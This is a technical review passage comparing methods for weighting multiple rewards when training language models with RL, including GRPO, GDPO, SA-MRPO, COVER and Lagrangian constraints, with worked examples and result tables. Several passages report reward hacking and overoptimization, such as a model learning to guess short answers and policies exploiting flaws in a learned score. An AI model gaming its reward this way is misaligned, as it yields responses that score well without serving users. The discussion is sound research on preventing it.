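| B | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | +1.20 |
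| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | −1.20 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 | +1.41 | +0.74 |

Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average sum, 9, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.71. The update then makes a correct response (A) less likely and a wrong one (D) more likely, and it treats B and C the same although only B is correct. Style outweighs correctness because its standard deviation is 1.12, compared with 0.5 for correctness.

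If we normalize each component first, correctness becomes +1, +1, −1, −1 and style becomes −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34. Adding these and rescaling gives the last column. B now has the highest advantage, and correct responses average +0.23, compared with −0.23 for wrong ones. D still has a positive advantage because its style score outweighs its wrong answer.

When two equally weighted components are each normalized within a group where both vary, neither can have a negative covariance with the total. Each normalized component has a variance of 1, so its covariance with their sum is $1+\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two and is at least $-1$. With three components, the covariance can still be negative if a component's correlations with the other two add up to less than $-1$.

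A developer could also have fixed this group by hand. Dividing the style score by 10 before adding gives sums of 1.7, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and GRPO then assigns +0.87, +1.12, −1.12 and −0.87, which favors both correct responses. Some of the benefit of normalizing each component therefore comes simply from correcting mismatched units.

### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, turned this into a training method. For response $j$ in a group, the combined advantage is

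$$A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation of component $k$ come from that group. GDPO then normalizes the combined advantages over the whole batch, so updates don't grow as the developer adds components. Without this second step, training occasionally failed to converge.

The main argument for GDPO is that it keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one response passes neither check, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the other passes one or both. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when it passes both. Another of the paper's examples doesn't work. Three responses earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. According to the paper, GDPO should give nonzero advantages here, but with equal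 weights the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

GDPO should also give small weights their intended effect. In the math experiment from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, GRPO's division canceled the weight of 0.1 on brevity whenever all eight answers were wrong. Under GDPO, a single short answer in such a group would get $0.1\sqrt{7} \approx 0.26$ before batch normalization, while a single correct answer in another group would get $0.9\sqrt{7} \approx 2.4$ for being correct. These values are calculated from the formula, as the experiment did not include GDPO.

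In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples of calling external tools. One reward, 0 or 1, checked the format. The other, from −3 to 3, compared the tool calls with the correct ones. Over five runs, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. A version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's correctness gains but failed to learn the format. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so GDPO also gave format a larger effective weight. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether GDPO did better because of that weight or because it makes finer distinctions between combinations of rewards.

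On math with a length limit, accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, was up to 6.3% higher than with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. More responses also stayed short. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that an easy reward could dominate a hard one despite having a much smaller weight. They had more success with a gate, which gave the easy reward only when the hard one passed a cut-off.

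Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose three of four responses have a perfect length score and the fourth is slightly too long. Their normalized scores are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73 whether the long response lost 0.01 points or a full point. A component whose scores are almost perfect can therefore still strongly influence training.

### Fading a component near its maximum

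Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address that problem with SA-MRPO, which reduces a component's weight as its average approaches the top of its range. The saturation of component $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{\bar{r}_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the average over the batch. GDPO's weight $w_k$ becomes

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^\gamma$$

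A larger exponent $\gamma$ makes the weight fall faster, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO back.

If the four responses in the table were the whole batch, correctness would have a saturation of 0.5 and style 0.85. With $\gamma = 1$, their weights would be 0.5 and 0.15, and the final advantages would be +0.80, +1.16, −1.16 and −0.80, so that both correct responses gain. Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which a response's advantage changes sign. For D, it is

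$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln(1.34/1)}{\ln(0.5/0.15)} \approx 0.24$$

The numerator compares how strongly style favors D with how strongly correctness counts against it, and the denominator compares how much room each component has left.

In their most controlled test, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for correct answers and short responses. Responses of up to 1,024 tokens received the full length reward, and those of 2,048 or more received none. SAW adjusts its weights according to how much each reward varies. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two or three seeds for the trained models.

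| Training | AIME24 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minerva | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 18.4 | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 22.2 | 51.4 | 70.9 | 25.7 | 42.6 | 487 |
| SAW | 25.6 | 61.9 | 75.1 | 27.2 | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 28.3 | 65.1 | 77.0 | 29.2 | 49.9 | 856 |

GDPO's responses ended up at less than half the length that already earned full reward, which suggests that training kept reacting to tiny differences in length. In a separate evaluation, its average length reward was 0.997 and its average correctness was 0.448. At those values, SA-MRPO would give correctness about 50 times the weight of length.

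SA-MRPO beat GDPO by 7.3 points on average. Its 2.5-point lead over SAW is close to the variation between seeds. On AIME24, the hardest of the four tests, every trained model did far worse than the untrained one. The average doesn't show this drop because gains on easier problems offset it.

In sampled tests with Qwen2.5 models and one training run per configuration, SA-MRPO had higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it exceeded the length budget more often in 10 of them. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write code, the share of tests passed rose on three of four benchmarks. On Codeforces, it rose from 10.6% to 12.9%, while the share of programs with errors rose from 8.6% to 9.0%.

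The exponent still needs tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, increasing it from 0.25 to 1 raised correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. For a 3-billion-parameter model in another set-up, an exponent of 0.5 gave the best average accuracy.

The rule also treats the last few points of a component as the least important. A safety check that 99% of responses pass would keep only 1% of its original weight at $\gamma = 1$, although the developer may care most about the 1% of responses that fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't force training to preserve a component's earlier gains. And the formula needs a maximum score, which a learned reward model usually doesn't have.

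### Favoring the worst-off component

*Tchebycheff scalarization* compares the components with one another. It sets an ideal value $z_i$ for each, measures how far each component falls short, and tries to shrink the largest weighted shortfall. Only the worst-off component counts at any moment. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) notes that the gradient therefore jumps when two objectives tie for worst. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) uses a smooth version to avoid this, and *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) writes one for rewards as

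$$S = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

where each $r_i$ is first rescaled to between 0 and 1. (This $\mu$ controls smoothness and is not a Lagrange multiplier.) Differentiating gives the effective weight on component $i$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_i} = w_i\,\frac{\exp\big(w_i(z_i-r_i)/\mu\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(w_j(z_j-r_j)/\mu\big)}$$

Suppose correctness averages 0.4 and clarity 0.9, both have a weight of 0.5, and the ideal value for each is 1.1. Correctness then gets 92% of the effective weight when $\mu = 0.1$ and 56% when $\mu = 1$. As $\mu$ shrinks toward zero, the worst-off component gets all the effective weight, and for a very large $\mu$ the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum.

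A second advantage of the smooth rule is that, when correctness is stuck at 0.4, it ranks a clarity of 0.9 above one of 0.5, while the plain rule ranks them equally. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the smooth rule can find every *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning one where no component can rise without another falling, and excludes all others.

A developer can apply the rule to batch averages or to the scores of each response. With pass-or-fail scores, applying the plain rule to each response gives full reward only when the response passes on every score. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Qwen3-4B learned from a similar reward to guess an answer in about nine tokens.

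*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) set out to test worst-case and softened worst-case rewards on language models. Lu and Jiang later included smooth Tchebycheff in their MATH-500 experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. With this method, final accuracy was 0.44, compared with about 0.36 for equal fixed weights, but still at least 0.10 below its peak.

### Rewarding new trade-offs

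*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. One depends on whether the latest checkpoint offers a combination of scores that earlier checkpoints did not. It measures this with the *hypervolume*. With two components, each checkpoint covers the rectangle between zero and its two scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered. A checkpoint with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 covers 0.30. A second checkpoint with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.04, because its rectangle extends past the first on one side.

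After each update, the method evaluates the model on validation prompts and computes the gain in hypervolume, $\Delta HV$. In the next update, it multiplies every response's weighted reward by

$$m = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

A gain of 0.04 gives a multiplier of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for no gain. The method keeps the developer's weights inside the sum, so it changes the size of the updates but not the balance between the components.

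Under ordinary GRPO, the multiplier should have no effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by $m$ leaves the advantages unchanged. The multiplier could matter only if the implementation skips that division or includes a KL penalty in the reward. The GRPO results therefore give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. The table shows how accuracy changed when Lu and colleagues added the multiplier to three sets of fixed weights while training Qwen3-8B on math for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. REINFORCE and RLOO are other reinforcement learning algorithms.

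| Algorithm | Accuracy weighted most | Equal weights | Brevity and clarity weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.018 | −0.007 | +0.003 |
| REINFORCE | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.012 |
| RLOO | +0.002 | +0.003 | +0.013 |

The changes under REINFORCE and RLOO are no larger than those under GRPO, so the results give little evidence that the multiplier helped accuracy. Length and clarity also rose in some cases and fell in others.

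The second method does change the balance, without needing the developer's preferences. It uses gradients to estimate how much overall improvement comes from learning each component, then shifts weight toward the components that contribute most. One natural measure is the inner product of a component's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, which is positive if a small step on that component would raise the total. Each update takes more compute because it needs a gradient for every component. Lu and colleagues report that when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the method produced better combinations of accuracy, length and clarity than three fixed weightings did, and in fewer steps. But it doesn't reliably prevent interference. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Base lost accuracy while this method was setting the weights.

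Lu and colleagues also argue against fixed weights on theoretical grounds, because a weighted sum can't reach trade-offs where the Pareto front curves inward. But across all possible distributions over responses, the front never curves inward, because choosing at random between two policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected rewards. A real network may be unable to represent such a mixture, so the objection could apply in practice, but how much it matters for language models is an empirical question.

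### Raising a weight when the covariance falls

COVER, Lu and Jiang's own controller, builds on their covariance law. For each component $m$, it computes the covariance within each prompt between the component's score and the weight that the clipped update gives the response. It averages these covariances over the batch to get $c_m$ and smooths the result over time:

$$\bar{c}_m \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar{c}_m + \tau\, c_m, \qquad \lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\big(\eta\,\max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)\big)$$

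Here $c_m^*$ is the target for the smoothed covariance, $\lambda_m$ is the component's weight, and $\tau$ and $\eta$ set the speed of the two updates. If the smoothed covariance stays 0.1 below its target and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight grows by 1% per update and doubles after about 70 updates. The weight never shrinks, although its share of the total can fall if other weights grow faster. A positive target lets COVER raise the weight before the covariance turns negative.

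Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. A target of zero gave the same result as fixed weights.

| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

The smoothed covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. A target of 0.15, the only one tested in that range, didn't help. With targets of 0.20 or more, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With a target of 0.40, the accuracy weight grew to 74% of the total. COVER therefore never stopped raising the accuracy weight in the runs that worked, and a schedule that steadily raised it might have done as well. The conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

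On the programming tasks in MBPP, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090. It did not prevent the collapse of coverage on XSum. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and ended above fixed weights. Lu and Jiang conclude that COVER works best when a component declines gradually, because the weight needs time to grow. With COVER, the developer doesn't have to measure a proxy point but still has to search for a target.

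### Lagrangians with fixed multipliers

Some papers derive a reward from a constrained problem and then keep the multipliers constant. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a small model to choose examples for a prompt, so that a frozen language model adopts a new fact without changing its answers about related ones. Their method, MO-IKE, uses the reward

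$$r = R - \lambda_P C_P - \lambda_N C_N$$

where $R$ is 1 if the edit succeeds, $C_P$ is 1 if the new fact fails to carry over to a paraphrased question, and $C_N$ is 1 if a neighboring fact changes. Each cost is 1 minus a success, so apart from a constant, which GRPO subtracts anyway, this is a weighted sum of three successes. The authors state that they do not solve a constrained program, because the multipliers are fixed settings.

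With Llama-3.2-3B, MO-IKE kept 57.7% of neighboring facts intact, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method. It kept 50.0% without either penalty, so about two-thirds of the gain came from other changes, such as letting the small model choose from more kinds of examples.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do the same with length. One model solves a problem, splits its reasoning into chunks and rates each chunk's importance from 1 to 5. A correct answer earns

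$$R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha\,(1 - C), \qquad C = \frac{\sum_i (5-w_i)\,|s_i|}{L}$$

where $|s_i|$ is the length of chunk $i$, $w_i$ its importance and $L$ the length of the longest correct response. A wrong answer earns nothing. The paper starts from a limit $\beta$ on the average of $C$, then fixes the multiplier at $\alpha$.

Matching the terms in the paper's derivation implies a limit of 1 on the average cost, but $\alpha$ stays the same whether that cost is 0.2 or 3, so training never enforces the limit. The match is also inexact because only correct answers receive the extra $\alpha$. In effect, the reward is a weighted sum gated by correctness. Chen and colleagues report responses 11.1% to 39.0% shorter, with accuracy gains of 4.33% to 10.02%. These results are evidence for penalizing unimportant text more heavily, but not evidence for or against using constraints.

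Without dual ascent or an equivalent calculation, nothing moves the multipliers in either method toward values that would enforce a limit.

### Past the proxy point

In the main experiments on dynamic weighting, SA-MRPO and COVER, the lagging component usually measured whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests. Optimizing such a component further is fairly safe, because a higher score nearly always means a better response. The evidence that these rules can improve a lagging component therefore comes mostly from components without an obvious proxy point. Claims about how the rules would behave with a learned reward model or a word-overlap score are inferences from their formulas.

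In the dialogue experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues, METEOR averaged 0.23 and the intent score 0.48 at the joint proxy point, both on scales from 0 to 1. At that point, SA-MRPO with equal starting weights and $\gamma = 1$ would give METEOR a weight of 0.77 and intent 0.52. Smooth Tchebycheff with $\mu = 0.1$ and an ideal of 1.1 would give METEOR 78% of the effective weight. Both rules would favor METEOR because its score is lower, even though any further increase in METEOR makes the text worse.

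COVER could make a similar mistake. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy weight on 77% of steps, mainly because accuracy had leveled off and its covariance had shrunk. This did little harm, since accuracy ended at 0.830, versus 0.848 with fixed weights. But a learned score may also level off once the policy has made all the real improvements the score rewards. A heavier weight would then push the policy toward exploiting flaws in the score, and COVER would not lower the weight again.

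Fading can stop a faulty component by accident if its proxy point lies near the top of its range. At an average of 0.95 and $\gamma = 1$, only 5% of the original weight remains. But a flaw that is easy to exploit may harm the model before the weight fades enough to prevent it. When Li, Woo and colleagues added a bonus for negative answers, nearly all answers became negative. A saturation rule would have faded that bonus only as negative answers became common, and by then the model might already have stopped solving the problems.

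In the closest direct test, Wang and colleagues randomly set a share of the length rewards to zero while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with one run for each setting. Zeroing 30% of them lowered correctness by 5.9 points under GDPO and by 2.1 under SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$, out of training gains of about 10 to 12 points. SA-MRPO did better even though the errors keep the average length reward below about 0.7, which stops that reward's weight from falling below about 40% of the original. Because random errors don't favor any particular kind of response, the policy can't learn to exploit them, so the experiment shows some tolerance of noise but doesn't test overoptimization.

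A developer who knows a proxy point could use it as the maximum in the saturation formula. With a maximum of 0.23 for METEOR and $\gamma = 1$, the weight would fall to 13% at an average of 0.20 and to zero at 0.23, if the saturation is capped at 1. The rule would then stop rewarding higher METEOR scores at about the right point. But it couldn't bring METEOR back down if training on the intent score raised it further, whereas an equality constraint or a ceiling could.

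## Comparing constrained training with tuned fixed weights

Measuring proxy points uses compute and labels that could instead go toward a wider search for fixed weights. With a KL term, some set of fixed weights has the same ideal policy as the constraints, so a good enough search might find those weights. A useful comparison would test which method produces the better model for the same effort.

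### What a fair test needs

Both methods should get the same compute and the same number of reference labels. If the thresholds come from ten exploratory runs and the fixed weights from a guess, the test mostly measures the value of tuning. The constrained method's share has to cover the search for the multipliers' learning rate. Sometimes it also has to cover a search for weights, as in the method of Li and colleagues, which sets minimum values for some rewards and combines the rest using preference weights that the developer sets in advance.

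The constrained and fixed-weight runs should also combine the reward components in the same way. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two ways of combining them on a toy task in which an agent has to reach a goal and is penalized for touching lava and, in half the settings, for using battery. The settings paired nine lava weights from 0 to 1 with two battery weights, one of them zero. When training added the rewards before computing advantages, a lava weight of only 0.01 pushed lava visits close to their minimum, and adding the battery penalty changed nothing. When training computed an advantage for each component and then added the advantages, the agent generally reached the goal more often and results varied less between seeds. The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel a small weight. If the fixed-weight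 runs add rewards and the constrained runs add advantages, the effect of this difference will look like a benefit of the constraints.

The final comparison needs a measure that was not used for tuning. Neither method trains on the reference score, but both use it to choose their settings, so both are fitted to its quirks. In their dialogue experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues gave each method ten tuning runs, but used the same average of six text metrics to choose the settings and to pick the winner. New raters and new prompts would give a less biased result.

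Each method also needs several seeds. The formula for the number of labels also applies to training runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the true difference between the methods, each method needs about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs, and slightly more when that number is small. In the math experiment by Lu and Jiang, the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base under equal weights had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about four runs per method, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 16. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base the standard deviation was 0.21, so even a difference of 0.10 would take about 70 runs per method to detect.

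Comparing one model from each method is often inconclusive, because one may be more accurate and the other briefer. It is better to train several models with each method, for instance using five length limits for constrained training and five brevity weights for fixed-weight training, and compare accuracy at the same length.

### A budget for three components

Suppose a developer has a reward model with three components and can do 25 tuning runs for each method. People label 100 answers at each of ten checkpoints in every run.

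| | Fixed weights | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 runs: five values for each of two free weights | 15 runs on single components, 6 on mixtures |
| Multipliers' learning rate | | 4 runs |
| Tuning labels | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Final runs with new seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Labels on the final models | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The whole test takes 60 runs and 54,000 labels. The labels cost about $22,000 at the $0.41 per answer that Wu and colleagues paid for rankings. Labeling ten checkpoints per run makes it possible to tune the stopping point of the fixed-weight runs as well as their weights. Tuning only the weights would put the fixed-weight method at a disadvantage, since the best weights depend on the length of training.

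The tuning scores will overestimate how good the winning weights are. If labels have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 100 labels has a standard error of 0.025. The fixed-weight method selects the checkpoint with the highest average out of 250, and even if all of them were equally good, that average would be about 0.07 too high. This bias is smaller for thresholds chosen from a surface fitted to all the labels, so the fixed-weight method should fit a surface over its weights too. The final runs use new seeds and labels to avoid the same bias. With 2,000 labels per method, label noise adds a standard error of only 0.008 to the difference between the methods, so the variation between the five seeds will usually matter more.

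The two methods could also share one search. A weight sweep already records every component's average and the reference score at each checkpoint. The developer can fit the surface to those records, find its highest point, and use the component averages there as thresholds. Both methods then start from the same information, and the test compares reusing the best weights with holding the averages at their best values. Four more runs for each method, to refine the weights or set the learning rate, bring the tuning to 33 runs instead of 50. The grid has to include some extreme weights, because the developer can't locate a component's peak from a sweep that never pushes the component past it.

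A third set of final runs is worth adding, with the weights fixed at the constrained runs' average multipliers. If these do as well as the constrained runs, the constraints were useful for finding weights, and later runs can use an ordinary weighted sum. If they do worse, changing the weights during training probably helped.

### Nine weighting methods on the same rewards

Lu and Jiang describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of such methods for aligning language models. They compared their own controller, COVER, with nine existing ways to combine rewards. COVER raises a component's weight when that component's covariance with the update falls below a target.

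Five of the nine work on the rewards. They are equal fixed weights, dynamic weighting, smooth Tchebycheff, PAMA and a Lagrangian method. The other four come from multi-task learning and use each component's gradient or loss:

- MGDA looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest norm.
- GradNorm adjusts the weights to balance the sizes of the gradients.
- Nash-MTL treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem between the components.
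- FAMO shifts the weights according to how quickly each component's loss is falling.

The study includes nine models, but the main ranking covers three small ones. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the paper shows results only for equal weights, dynamic weighting or COVER.

The table below counts the runs that meet Lu and Jiang's definition of interference, which excludes drops smaller than a noise floor or smaller than 15% of a component's range. The noise floor is the median absolute deviation of changes between consecutive evaluations. Under equal weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy ranged from about 0.02 to 0.50, so the 15% limit was about 0.07. The average drop was 0.14.

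| Model | Runs with interference, REINFORCE | Runs with interference, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Total** | **19 of 30** | **20 of 30** |

The paper's text gives 21 for GRPO, but its counts for the three models add up to 20. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. The counts are a poor way to rank methods, because a method that never learns has no peak to fall from. For example, PAMA showed no interference on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base under REINFORCE because it failed to learn the task. On the instruction-tuned model, every method except PAMA ended with accuracy between 0.38 and 0.46, below the 0.48 the model had before training.

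### How the Lagrangian method did

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the Lagrangian method and smooth Tchebycheff reached the highest final accuracy, 0.44, compared with 0.42 for COVER, but their responses were three to four times as long. Under GRPO, both methods were again more accurate than COVER on the two Qwen2.5 models, and their responses were longer and less clear. The result is therefore probably not due to chance.

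The Lagrangian method may have done well mainly by giving accuracy more weight for much of the run. It maximized accuracy with floors of 0.9 on clarity and conciseness, and its multipliers started at zero, so at first it trained on accuracy alone. In Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only runs, conciseness ended at about 0.60, which is 0.30 below the floor. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.01, a gap of that size raises the conciseness multiplier by 0.003 per update, so the multiplier would need about 330 updates to match the weight on accuracy. Fixed weights can also favor accuracy, but the comparison included only equal weights.

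We can roughly estimate what other fixed weights would have achieved by sending some prompts to the equal-weight model and the rest to the accuracy-only model.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.36 | 113 |
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 505 |
| 37% of prompts to the first, 63% to the second | 0.47 | 360 |
| Lagrangian | 0.44 | about 360 to 480 |

The Lagrangian method's length is an estimate, based on the 120 tokens that COVER averaged in other runs. By this estimate, a mixture of two fixed-weight models matches or beats it on both measures. The comparison is crude because the Lagrangian result is a single run and the training lengths differ. But it shows why the whole trade-off curve is needed, since the Lagrangian method looks more accurate when compared with the equal-weight model alone.

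The conciseness floor was also hard to hold because it required 90% of responses to be shorter than a running average. Once response length stabilizes, the average gradually catches up and perhaps only half of responses fall below it, so meeting the floor requires responses to keep shrinking. A fixed token limit would have been easier to meet and would have meant the same length in every run.

Each method had only one run per model, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The COVER run ended at 0.42, down 0.04 from its peak. Over three seeds, apparently with the same settings, COVER averaged 0.35 and fell by 0.16. That 0.07 gap is more than three times the 0.02 that separated COVER from the Lagrangian method, though part of it might be due to the three-seed runs being shorter, at 315 steps instead of 560.

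### Instruction following, where equal weights tied

The IFEval experiment compared the same ten methods on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the results include the variation between runs. "Helpfulness" here is a word count capped at 150. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
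| COVER | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.890 |
| Dynamic weighting | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.899 |
| Equal weights | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
| GradNorm | 0.675 | 0.921 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.961 |
| MGDA | 0.541 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.485 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| PAMA | 0.258 | 0.969 | 0.068 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.241 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the criterion. The Lagrangian method followed the most instructions, while MGDA had the highest total of the three scores. Lu and Jiang emphasize that only equal weights, dynamic weighting and COVER kept every score above 0.69, and these three differ by at most 0.03 on any component. Researchers have to choose the criterion before seeing the results, because afterward they could pick one that favors any of several methods. Smooth Tchebycheff, which tied for the highest accuracy on math, collapsed here to one-token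 responses.

The Lagrangian method led on instruction following but violated one of its constraints. Its floors were 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.85 for conciseness, and it missed the conciseness floor by 0.27. With a learning rate of 0.01, a constant gap of that size would raise the multiplier to only 0.8 in 300 updates. With a higher learning rate, the method might have met the floor, but it would probably have followed fewer instructions, so this result is weak evidence of what a well-tuned constraint would achieve.

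Lu and Jiang also tried three unequal sets of fixed weights on this task. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.33 to 0.34, 0.45 and 0.55, the share of instructions followed fell from 0.693 to 0.676, 0.626 and 0.612. No setting gave instruction following, the component that mattered most, a weight above 0.35, so the sweep can't show whether tuned fixed weights would have matched the Lagrangian method's 0.755.

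One of the three settings held the weights at COVER's averages over training, which makes it a useful control. It scored 0.676 on instruction following, compared with 0.714 for COVER, and Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that the timing of weight changes matters. If each score is an average over three seeds, the difference falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. Equal weights, which are almost identical to COVER's averages, scored 0.693.

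Equal fixed weights also tied with COVER on Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO, with both reaching a math accuracy of 0.62. Under REINFORCE on the same model, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak with equal weights and 0.04 with COVER, which finished at 0.65. A developer who changes the algorithm should therefore repeat the comparison.

### A constrained baseline with one reward model

Dai and colleagues used constrained PPO as a baseline for Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), their method against overoptimization. BSPO assigns a very low value to tokens that are extremely unlikely to appear in the reward model's training data. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the reference score. Three smaller models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, were trained on its labels and served as the training reward for Alpaca-7B.

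Dai and colleagues looked for the proxy point in several PPO runs without a KL penalty, as Moskovitz and colleagues had done, and used the most conservative value. The constrained runs used ξ-PPO, the equality version that had narrowly done best in the dialogue experiment. With only one reward, the mixed advantage gives that reward a weight of $\mu$ and the KL term $1-\mu$. The original method uses tanh to keep $\mu$ between −1 and 1, which makes $\mu$ slow to leave either limit. Large batches left few training steps, and the multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. Dai and colleagues replaced tanh with clipping, which removes this delay.

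Constrained PPO held the training reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Training was also unstable, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the Lagrangian approach. Response lengths varied more unpredictably than with any other method they tested. BSPO reached the highest gold scores. Dai and colleagues did not include constrained PPO in their separate test with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

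With only one reward, the KL coefficient still acts as a fixed weight. Holding $\mu$ at 0.8, for example, gives the reward four times the weight of the KL term, which is equivalent to an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.25. A sweep over KL coefficients would therefore have been the natural baseline for constrained training. Dai and colleagues ran such a sweep but used it to test BSPO. They included one KL-penalty baseline alongside constrained PPO, and suggest that both methods may prevent overoptimization only close to the initial policy.

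In this experiment, a single threshold did not determine the policy's quality, even when set at a cautious proxy point, so someone still needs to check the reference score during a constrained run and choose a checkpoint.

### Other comparisons and developers' choices

Most other tests fall short of the design above in at least one way. Safe RLHF beat seven fixed weights, but those weights formed a coarse grid. CGPO beat PPO, but it used judges that PPO didn't have. Constrained training has also tied with a plain sum of rewards. For example, in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, both methods taught the model to guess short answers.

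Developers have published methods that use gates and methods that use fixed sums. Meta used a gate for Llama 2, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards use fixed weights. Lu and Jiang cite the 2025 technical report on Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as an example of static weights. They describe combining objectives into a single score, with static or changing weights, as common practice. These choices show that a method is workable in a large training run, but they are weak evidence that it beats the alternatives, since a developer may prefer a fixed sum simply because it has fewer parts that can fail.
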